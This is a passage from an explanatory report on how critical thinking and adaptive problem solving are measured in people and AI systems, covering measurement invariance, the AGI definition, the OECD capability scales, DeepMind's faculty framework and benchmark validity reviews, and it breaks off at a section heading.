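The second cycle of the OECD's survey of adult skills introduced adaptive problem solving, in which the situation may change while the person is working on the problem. For example, someone might plan a route that stops at a school and a shop and reaches the station before a train leaves, then learn that a road has closed. They have to notice that the closure matters, work out which parts of the plan still hold and replace the rest. A benchmark that presents the full problem at the start and scores one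 final answer does not test this, although a general assistant often has to do it when users add or change requirements halfway through.

### One general skill or many kinds of subject knowledge

In *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981), the philosopher John McPeck argued that thinking is always about something, and that what counts as a good reason differs between fields. A historian judging whether a letter is forged and a doctor judging whether a drug works both evaluate evidence, but knowing how to do one does not prepare a person to do the other. McPeck therefore argued against treating critical thinking as a single teachable skill. Ennis replied that some principles apply almost everywhere, such as considering whether a source has a conflict of interest, but accepted that people also need to know the subject.

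The Delphi panel took a position close to Ennis's. It found that the skills transcend particular subjects, but that using them successfully in some contexts "demands domain-specific knowledge", including knowledge of a field's methods. Peczuh and colleagues still describe the question as open.

Experiments show that people often fail to carry reasoning over to a new subject. In one well-known task, participants see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Griggs and Cox (1982) found that none of their participants solved an abstract version with letters and numbers, but nearly three quarters solved a logically identical version about checking whether people drinking beer were old enough. Gick and Holyoak (1980) had people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once, then asked them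 how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. Most could apply the idea, by aiming several weak rays from different directions, once they were told that the story might help, but far fewer noticed its relevance unprompted.

Other results suggest a more general skill. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) found that graduate training in psychology and medicine improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday events, while training in chemistry did not. In a review of 117 studies of teaching critical thinking, Abrami and colleagues (2008) found an average improvement of about a third of a standard deviation. Courses that explicitly taught general principles alongside a subject did best, with an average improvement of 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for courses that immersed students in a subject without spelling out the principles. These results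 suggest that people can learn principles that apply to several subjects but do not automatically transfer them, and that practice within a subject helps people recognise when to use them. This is closer to Ennis's view than to McPeck's, although it supports McPeck's doubts about teaching or testing critical thinking without any subject matter.

If critical thinking is largely one general skill, a model that evaluates arguments well in medicine, law and history should also do so in an untested field. If it depends mostly on the subject, high scores in other fields add little evidence, and the evaluator has to know how well the model understands the new one. Language models have some knowledge of nearly every published subject, so lack of knowledge may limit them less often than it limits people. It will still limit them on questions about a company's internal procedures, very recent events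 and fields with little written material.

An evaluator can investigate this by checking how much of the agreement between two critical thinking tests remains after allowing for knowledge. The partial correlation of scores x and y, holding knowledge z constant, is

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²))

Suppose that, across many models, scores for judging medical arguments and historical arguments correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.7 with a test of general knowledge. The partial correlation between the two argument scores, controlling for the knowledge test, is (0.6 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.22. Whatever the knowledge test measures would then account for most of the apparent generality. Because a knowledge test may require some reasoning, controlling for it can also remove part of the skill the evaluator is looking for.

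### When the same item measures different things

Comparing two groups on a test requires measurement invariance, which means that an item relates to the construct in the same way in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give the formal condition:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the response, ξ (xi) is the level of the construct, g is the group, and F is the distribution of responses. People with the same level of the construct should have the same expected response, whatever their group. An item that breaks this rule shows what psychologists call differential item functioning.

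Suppose two groups have the same mix of abilities. Group A has never seen a certain item, while 60 per cent of group B remember its answer from a practice book. The rest of group B work it out exactly as group A does. If p is the chance of success for someone in group A, the chance for someone of equal ability in group B is 0.6 + 0.4p. For an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 in the item response model, the results are:

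| Ability | Correct in group A | Correct in group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 71% | 44 points |
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 1 | 73% | 89% | 16 points |

A tester who did not know about the practice book could conclude that group B reasons better. At ability 0, the item appears about 1.4 units easier for group B than it is, because someone seeing it for the first time would need an ability of about 1.4 to have an 80 per cent chance of answering correctly. The item also separates strong from weak members of group B less well, since most of them are remembering the answer rather than reasoning.

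To detect this, testers compare how people from the two groups who scored similarly on the other items do on the suspect item. A difference in average scores is not enough to show that an item is biased. In PISA 2012, for instance, the OECD found that boys outperformed girls in individual problem solving in 23 countries and economies, and girls outperformed boys in five. Those results could reflect real differences in performance, biased items or both.

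Matching fails if every item has leaked. On a test of 20 leaked items, an average member of group B would get 16 right, and the tester would match that person with someone in group A who also got 16. Every item would then seem to behave normally, because the score used for matching is inflated. Testers therefore need some "anchor" items that they have good reason to think work the same way in both groups. For a language model trained on much of the public internet, testers usually have to write new items to serve as anchors.

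### Giving human tests to models

The OECD has compared GPT models with 15-year-old students on PISA questions in reading, mathematics and science. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that both versions tested outperformed the average student in reading. Schleicher's *ChatGPT and PISA* reports that ChatGPT answered 28 per cent of a set of mathematics tasks in March 2022, but ChatGPT came out late that year, so the date must be wrong or refer to an earlier model. EdCentral's repost of the article gives a figure of 46 per cent for March 2023 and says that the share of science tasks answered correctly had risen from 65 to 85 per cent. These comparisons do not establish that a model with a 15-year-old's score has a 15-year-old's abilities, because that would require the questions to measure the same abilities in both.

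Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, checked one part of that assumption, that questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. They used four sets of questions whose difficulty for human test-takers was known. The medical set had 667 questions from the United States licensing exam, each tried out on more than 300 medical students. The other sets were 793 Cambridge questions on English reading, and 1,338 verbal and 1,385 mathematical questions from the SAT, a college admission test. They had 21 models answer the questions, treated the models as a class of students, and used item response theory to estimate how hard each question was for them.

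| Exam | Rank correlation between human and model difficulty | Questions that 90% of models solve | Share of the hardest third for people that over 90% of models solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT verbal | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

In medicine, how hard students found a question barely predicted whether the models would struggle with it. Nearly all models solved 70 per cent of the questions that students found hardest, compared with 76 per cent of the whole exam. Human difficulty was of some use in the other three exams, where questions that were hard for people were less likely to be easy for nearly every model. Most models failed no more than 1.3 per cent of the questions that people found easy, though this is partly because the stronger models did well on almost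 everything.

The low correlations somewhat overstate the mismatch. Questions that nearly every model solves can't be reliably ranked by their difficulty for models. Twenty-one models, several of them closely related, are also a small sample. Any memorised questions would distort the results too. None of this justifies treating a model's success on a hard human exam as evidence that it could handle anything people find easier.

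Models are also bad at estimating how difficult people find questions. When Li and colleagues showed models each question with its answer and asked how hard students would find it, the models' estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the actual difficulty. Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Advanced models tended to overestimate the students. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) likewise found that GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of items in a large reading and writing test. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites the same error in ten models on a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 items. Evaluators who want human difficulty ratings should get them from human data where they can.

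Invariance requires an item to reflect the same construct in people and models, as well as to be equally difficult for both. Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with the personality questionnaire item "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, the trait it is supposed to measure. A loading is the strength of the link between an item and a factor, and its square gives the share of variation that the factor explains, here 36 per cent. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the factor explained only about 6 per cent of the variation. The item had no strong link with any of the other four traits either.

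This result is good evidence against reading GPT-4's answers as a human personality profile, but its scope is limited. The 470 people differed from each other, whereas the 100 sets of answers came from one model and varied because of random sampling. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 statements, so the researchers had to leave those out. A comparison across many models could produce a different structure. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also found that loadings in samples of model answers differed substantially from those in human answers.

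An evaluator who checks only a test's internal consistency can miss the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a study in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points. Their answers did not follow the five-factor pattern found in people, even where the usual measure of internal consistency was acceptable.

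Invariance can also fail between AI systems or conditions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared items in English with the same items in other languages. An average of 48 per cent of items functioned differently from their English versions on MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and 32 per cent did on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Across both benchmarks, the average shift in difficulty changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points for a system whose ability matched the item's difficulty. A difficulty estimate from English data may therefore be badly wrong for a user who writes in Swahili, the language with the highest rate of differently functioning items on MMLU.

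Training on particular subjects has a similar effect. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If further training raises a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points, the model gains about 176 correct answers in law but only about 30 in chemistry. The simple average therefore rises much more after training on law, though there is no obvious reason to think that learning law adds more to general intelligence than learning chemistry does.

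Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI, and should develop tests around the ways AI systems actually differ. They would still use benchmarks to rank models. Their case is strong against assuming that a test score means the same thing for an AI as for a human, but weaker against borrowing individual items, which can be useful if evaluators establish from AI data what those items measure.

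### A human map of abilities applied to AI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies a theory of human abilities to AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from more than a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about new problems in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom.

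*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from the theory and explains that the AGI definition leaves out six. Five of these concern smell, touch and movement, and the sixth is specialised knowledge of particular fields. That last omission matters if McPeck is even partly right, because expertise in a field may determine how well a system reasons about it. The definition arranges the remaining abilities into ten domains and gives each a weight of 10 per cent:

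| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what others know or believe) two each, and planning and adaptation (inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback) one each. GPT-5 lost two points in induction and one in adaptation, and received full marks on the rest. Critical thinking is not a separate domain. Planning and adaptation, the parts closest to adaptive problem solving, account for only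 two of the 100 total points, so a system could be very poor at handling changing problems and still lose very few points.

The definition specifies kinds of tasks and gives examples, but it is not a fixed test. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available, and accept that different graders may give different scores. The lack of a fixed test makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but the reliability of the scores is unknown until several graders score the same system independently.

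Adding up the points lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent but nothing for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a measure that penalises uneven profiles by combining a range of averages, from the ordinary mean to the much stricter harmonic mean. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24 per cent and GPT-4 scores 7 per cent.

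Fourati's objection to the simple sum is sound, but the alternative has its own weakness. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth, and obtains a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5. Replacing them with 1 per cent would have given about 39 per cent. This arbitrary choice therefore affects the score more than most real differences between models do. Fourati also notes that 24 per cent is closer than the simple total to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning benchmark, but percentages on unrelated scales can be close by accident.

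The weights are open to dispute too. If only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted, GPT-5 would score 36 out of 40, or 90 per cent. If long-term memory storage made up half the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, it would score about 32 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the underlying theory is fixed, but that researchers still choose the weights, the memory conditions, how to adapt human tests to machines and how to combine scores.

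A deeper objection concerns measurement invariance. The theory groups abilities according to how people's scores cluster, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not show that AI systems' scores cluster the same way. They also do not show that the total score predicts performance elsewhere, and they state that it is not a direct predictor of automation. The profile is useful as a checklist of things that most educated adults can do and a given system cannot, but it has not yet been tested as a basis for forecasting performance on unfamiliar tasks.

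The scores are also old. Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, and much stronger models have appeared since. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the definition, objected that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. But according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus then turned to ten other requirements instead of scoring Astra on the definition's ten domains.

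AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with several proposed tests of general intelligence. One is ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The task is much closer to adaptive problem solving than a written exam is, and the higher score is strong evidence that Astra can solve problems this way under favourable conditions. The 37-point gap also shows how much a judgement of ability can depend on whether the evaluator counts a memory aid as part of the system.

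## Expert scales for rating AI systems

Evaluators can describe weaker and stronger performance in words and ask experts which description fits an AI system, instead of scoring the system on a test. The OECD used this method for its AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025. Two of the nine scales are "Problem solving" and "Metacognition and critical thinking" (metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking). In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a framework that also starts from human abilities but compares AI systems with a sample of adults instead of relying on expert judgment.

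### How the OECD built its scales

Like Wang and colleagues, the OECD prefers measuring a few broad capabilities to listing thousands of tasks. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* adds that a single work task typically needs several skills. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales. In late 2024, 25 researchers in AI, psychology and education reviewed them, some judging the whole framework and others a single scale. The OECD calls the result a beta version.

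Each scale has five levels, ordered by difficulty for AI. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The levels are meant to differ in kind, not just by a few points on a test. The experts rate AI at the highest level where it performs reliably, using benchmark results, competitions and analyses of individual systems. Standard benchmarks often exist for the middle levels, but the experts have to estimate performance at many of the upper levels because those have none.

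The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires a system to show most aspects of a level "consistently and reliably" to be rated at that level. Under this rule, language models only just reached level 3 for language. They reasoned poorly, invented facts and could not learn as they went, but they had most of the level's other features. In its account of the method, however, the OECD writes that a rating means AI can reproduce all aspects of the capability up to that level, though any one system may lack some. This difference affects forecasts because a system that has only most aspects of a level may lack one that a new task at that level requires.

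### The problem-solving scale

Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen wrote the problem-solving scale. They name four sources of difficulty: the type of solution required, the range of alternatives to consider, the expert knowledge involved, and the work of turning a situation into a problem one can reason about. They think most of what AI still lacks concerns the last two. In shortened form, the OECD defines the levels as follows:

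| Level | Problems that AI can solve |
|---|---|
| 1 | Structured problems in precise technical terms, such as equations or logical constraints |
| 2 | Problems in a field's usual concepts, which combine calculation with reasoning about how a situation may change |
| 3 | Problems in everyday language, including social and ethical problems if someone states them directly |
| 4 | Everyday and some professional problems that the system must identify for itself in a complex social setting |
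| 5 | Unstructured, socially complex problems that draw on several fields and interact with other problems |

Staffing a hospital ward could illustrate how the higher levels of the scale require more work to find and frame the problem. At level 1, the system receives a list of nurses, shifts and formal rules, and fills in the rota. At level 3, a manager describes the same problem in an ordinary e-mail, and the system has to work out the rules. At level 4, nobody asks for a new rota, and the system has to notice from staff messages that the current one is causing problems. At level 5, it also has to deal with employment law, a dispute between colleagues and the effects on other wards.

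The experts rated AI as of November 2024 at level 2. They did so because of symbolic systems, programs that apply explicit rules and formulas, which already outperformed people in narrow areas such as logistics planning. Language models could take in a problem described in everyday words, as level 3 requires, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1. The experts also found them brittle because they hallucinated, or presented invented information as fact. They thought this was still true of the preview of OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model. In the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, the project's team puts language models at level 1 overall.

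"AI is at level 2" therefore described the best systems in the field, not the chatbots people were using. The mixed result for language models also casts doubt on the order of the levels. If level 3 were harder than level 2 for every system, users could infer from a system's level that it could handle everything below. Language models met part of level 3 without reaching level 2, so a single number could not describe them well.

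### The critical thinking scale

José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen built their scale on three dimensions. The first is how far a task requires the system to assess its strategy and monitor its progress. The second is how accurately the system judges whether it knows a fact or can solve a problem. The third is how well it identifies what information it has and what it still needs. Most of this corresponds to self-regulation, one of the six skills in Facione's Delphi study. Evaluating other people's arguments, which that panel considered central, plays a much smaller part, so a high rating would suggest that a system knows its own limits, but not necessarily that it could find flaws in someone else's argument.

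The levels describe what tasks demand, an approach that ADeLe also takes to test items. The OECD gives an example for each:

| Level | What the task demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple judgements about a familiar subject, with most details provided | A robot works out how long it will take to cook a vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests |
| 2 | Informed guesses about a partly familiar subject, with some information missing | An assistant does the weekly shopping on a budget, replaces unavailable products and asks the customer only when in doubt |
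| 3 | Critical evaluation of one's own knowledge, and combining familiar with unfamiliar ideas | A robot works out how to use a kind of door handle it has never seen |
| 4 | Careful judgement of one's confidence on complex problems in unfamiliar fields | An assistant decides whether some paperwork has all its attachments or it needs to ask someone |
| 5 | Trade-offs between goals, resources and skills, including when to delegate or give up | An assistant finds a file whose name refers to an eclipse or something similar, and e-mails it to Jason |

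The examples do not clearly become harder as the levels rise. Finding and sending a file looks easier than working out an unfamiliar door handle and hardly seems to need the trade-offs in the definition of level 5. Experts who rely on the examples could therefore place a new task at a different level than experts who rely on the definitions.

Hernández-Orallo and Chen tried the scale on three sets of BIG-Bench questions, which test whether a model can tell what information a question requires, judge whether a fact is knowable, and reason about conflicting evidence. They estimated how much metacognition and critical thinking each question demanded, then compared the models' performance with those estimates. They also used general benchmarks to help separate these demands from overall difficulty. This gives the scale a better basis than opinion alone. But the examples in the scale involve carrying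 out a task and coping with what happens, which short questions do not test.

The OECD's overview puts the most advanced language models of November 2024 at level 2. They could monitor their understanding and adjust their approach, but they struggled to integrate unfamiliar information and evaluate their own knowledge, both of which level 3 requires. The full description of the scale instead puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3". The disagreement is about whether the models could evaluate their own knowledge, which is especially important when a user asks about something unfamiliar.

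### Why the levels are hard to compare

Critical thinking first appears at level 5 of the language scale, but the critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 of the critical thinking scale. The OECD acknowledges this mismatch, attributes it to different views about how hard hallucination will be to fix, and says that future versions may need to harmonise the scales. The mismatch is partly defensible because the language scale refers to critical thinking in real-life environments, combined with real-time knowledge, which may be harder than evaluating what one already knows. Still, level 3 on one scale need not be as close to human ability as level 3 on another, so averaging the levels would make little sense. The scales also differ in whether they compare AI with average people or with experts.

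All nine ratings were either 2 or 3. The OECD explains that this is an indirect result of how the experts defined the levels, with past achievements at the bottom and remaining challenges at the top. Suppose that reaching human ability takes ten steps and AI has completed six. The same AI would be at level 2 if the experts divided those six steps into two levels, and at level 4 if they divided them into four.

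*From PISA to AI* concludes that AI was "still well behind humans across all scales". The numbers alone cannot support that conclusion, so it needs support from the descriptions of the upper levels. A later rise from level 2 to level 4 would be more informative, provided the descriptions stayed the same.

### What later systems can do

The November 2024 ratings no longer describe the latest AI systems. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026, and the team intended the next edition to rate newer reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

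AI has since improved a great deal. The AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra's scores as 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person in 96 per cent of the stages of ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a special setup.

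Given these results, a level 1 rating for language models on problem solving is out of date. FrontierMath contains the kind of specialist problems that level 2 describes, and Astra solves nearly all of them. The evidence for level 4 is weaker, because in most of these tests the system is told what to do. In ARC-AGI-3 the system has to discover the goal itself, but the test lacks the complex social setting that level 4 requires.

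The e-mail example from level 5 of the critical thinking scale is an ordinary computer task. Systems like Astra can do many such tasks, but a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 falls short of consistent, reliable performance.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (which include planning and switching between ways of thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several basic faculties.

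Problem solving is a composite faculty that relies heavily on planning, reasoning and learning from information in the prompt. A solver must represent the problem, retrieve relevant knowledge, set subgoals, plan a sequence of actions and carry it out, much as in Newell and Simon's account. Testing the basic faculties separately could help explain why a system fails at problem solving. But reasoning and problem solving overlap. The appendix lists mathematical reasoning under reasoning and mathematical problem solving under problem solving, so scores for the two faculties may correlate strongly. Evaluators would need evidence of discriminant validity before treating them as separate abilities.

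Critical thinking has no entry of its own. The Delphi panel's six skills correspond roughly to these parts of the appendix:

| Delphi skill | Nearest entries in DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | Language comprehension |
| Analysis | Language comprehension and deductive reasoning |
| Evaluation | Deductive and inductive reasoning |
| Inference | Deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (finding the most likely explanation) |
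| Explanation | Text generation and reasoning |
| Self-regulation | Confidence calibration, error monitoring and error correction |

Evaluation fits least well because judging the credibility of a source is not a listed ability, although reasoning tests can show whether a system recognises that a conclusion does not follow. The entry "source judgments" concerns remembering where information came from. A system could therefore have a complete profile even if nobody had tested whether it can tell a trustworthy report from a poor one. Burnell and colleagues also treat propensities separately from the profile.

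### Measuring systems against people

Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage evaluation. In the first stage, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and they should be held out, meaning kept private so that the system cannot have learned the answers. An independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.

Next, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Evaluators then calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties. These percentiles make up the system's cognitive profile.

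Percentiles are easy to understand, but they compress differences at the top. If adults' reasoning scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a system that improves from 60 to 70 moves from the 50th percentile to the 84th, while one that improves from 80 to 90 moves only from about the 98th to the 99.9th. In a sample of 100 adults, whether a system reaches the 99th percentile can also depend on one person's score.

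Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty shows "significant cognitive weaknesses". This standard is too strict. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. Human abilities correlate, so the true share would be larger, but many capable adults would still fail. A system at the 45th percentile for attention outperforms 45 per cent of the sample, so its weakness in attention is not serious.

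The paper also recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. This makes scores harder to interpret, since a system that can search the web during a test of historical knowledge no longer relies on memory. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still measures search. The paper illustrates the profiles with three hypothetical systems and does not score any real one.

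### What the competition produced

DeepMind asked outside researchers for some of the missing tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. It covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Problem solving had no track, although executive functions include planning, a main component of problem solving.

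A prize-winning entry in that track, Turn Bench, tests planning and adaptation with simple games. *Designing Games for LLMs*, an account by one of its creators, describes a farming game in which players either gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. The goal changes partway through, so a good plan may become a bad one. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake" but kept building. A test that only asked it to spot the mistake would have overestimated its ability to adapt.

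Five people tried the games and found them trivial, but five testers are too few for the representative baseline that DeepMind wants. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, Turn Bench's creator writes that a good evaluation should either closely match real use or give stable results when prompts and contexts change, and acknowledges that the benchmark does neither.

Another entry shows how quickly performance can change within one kind of task. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models assign employees to shifts. Conventional software calculates the best possible schedule, and each model receives a score from 0 to 100 against it. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 slots. These are the results for four leading models and the average for all models tested:

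| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
| Average of all models | 81.5 | 58.3 | 28.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came last of these four on small and medium scheduling problems but second on large ones, so the ranking on small problems did not reliably predict the ranking on large ones, even though the type of problem was the same. The large problems may also test whether a model can produce a very long answer without slips, so the decline in scores isn't necessarily due to planning alone.

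An opinion article, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, reports that one of the grand prizes went to GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that another winning entry was plainly AI-generated. The complaints are a reason to check that entry's items carefully before using it, though AI authorship wouldn't by itself make the benchmark invalid. In November 2026, DeepMind and Kaggle began another competition, this time on reliability. Kelly's (2026) *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* announced it together with a test of 544 prompts.

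### Forecasts from levels and percentiles

To use the OECD's scales for an unforeseen task, someone has to decide which level the task belongs to and compare it with AI's current level. The OECD applies similar reasoning when it maps its scales to occupations. The method works even where no test exists, as with noticing a problem nobody has mentioned. But a level doesn't give a probability of success, and experts may disagree about where the new task belongs. Someone would have to check their forecasts against results to learn how often they are right.

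DeepMind's method would produce numbers with uncertainty estimates that other evaluators could check. Held-out tasks would also show whether a system can handle questions it has not seen. However, test designers would still choose which kinds of tasks to include, and a user may ask for something quite different.

A percentile also describes how a system compares with people, not its chance of success. A system at the 90th percentile for planning may well fail a task that only 2 per cent of adults can do, and it may also fail one that almost every adult can do. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still need to establish how the faculties relate to real-world performance, and recommend testing a system directly on the work it will do.

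Evaluators could combine the two approaches by writing several held-out tasks for each OECD level and giving them to people and AI systems. The results would show whether tasks at higher levels are harder, and whether success on some tasks at a level predicts success on others. The OECD intends to identify levels that lack adequate tests and begin developing new tests in 2027, which could lead in this direction.

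## What existing AI benchmarks of these abilities contain

Developers mostly report how AI systems do on existing benchmarks, many of which are supposed to measure "reasoning" or "problem solving". How well a score measures either ability depends on what the test items require, which benchmark makers often don't examine.

### How 445 benchmarks define what they measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The search covered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 with "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini removed papers that did not fit the criteria, which left 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445. One reviewer per paper then answered a fixed set of questions about what the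 benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its makers' claims. A second reviewer did the same for 46 of the papers. Agreement between reviewers was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance), so the review's percentages are approximate.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
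| Compares results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The top two figures make the field look better than it is. Reviewers considered 47.8 per cent of the definitions contested, meaning that other researchers use the same term differently. A mere suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones could also count as "evidence".

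Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers:

- define the ability precisely and measure its parts separately
- control for other skills that the tasks require, such as following a strict answer format
- choose items that represent the whole range of tasks
- explain the limits of any dataset they reuse
- keep some items private and check whether models have already seen the others
- report sample sizes and uncertainty
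- analyse the errors that models make
- justify each step from the definition to the final claim.

The advice on choosing items matters most for unforeseen tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. It uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues also apply their list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that its makers called useful for probing informal reasoning, and find it generally valid for school mathematics. But the problems also require reading comprehension, models have probably seen some of them in training, and the makers did not analyse errors. Bean and colleagues are less satisfied when people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

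The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Newer critical thinking benchmarks follow some of its advice, though unevenly.

### Asking critical questions about an argument

In the benchmark that Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) describe in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, a model reads a contribution to a real debate and writes three questions that could undermine its arguments. An invented item, much shorter than the real ones, might be:

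*Our neighbours planted marigolds and had no greenfly this year, so marigolds will protect our roses.*

Journalists and fact-checkers labelled almost 5,000 questions about arguments as useful, unhelpful or invalid, with moderate agreement (0.54). For example, "Did the neighbours have greenfly before they planted marigolds?" is useful because the answer could weaken the argument, while "What did the neighbours plant?" is not, because it only tests reading.

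A program scores each new question by looking for a labelled question that asks for the same information and copying its label. Calvo Figueras and Agerri chose this method because language models that labelled questions directly hardly agreed with human judges. A question with no match counts as not useful, which slightly lowers the scores.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of 11 models, with an average of 56.65 per cent useful questions across three scoring methods, followed by o4-mini at 54.14 per cent. The test set has 34 texts, or 102 questions per run, so this gap amounts to two or three questions. A system that picked at random from the original list of labelled questions would score about 43 per cent. Claude relied heavily on one template, "What evidence supports the claim that …?", although it chose the claims well. The template would work in many unfamiliar debates, but using it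 does not show that the model had analysed how each argument worked.

All 11 models are now old, and the task has attracted little work since. *CRITICS* (Agerri, Aldabe and colleagues, September 2026) still described the task as largely unexplored.

### Spotting a faulty premise

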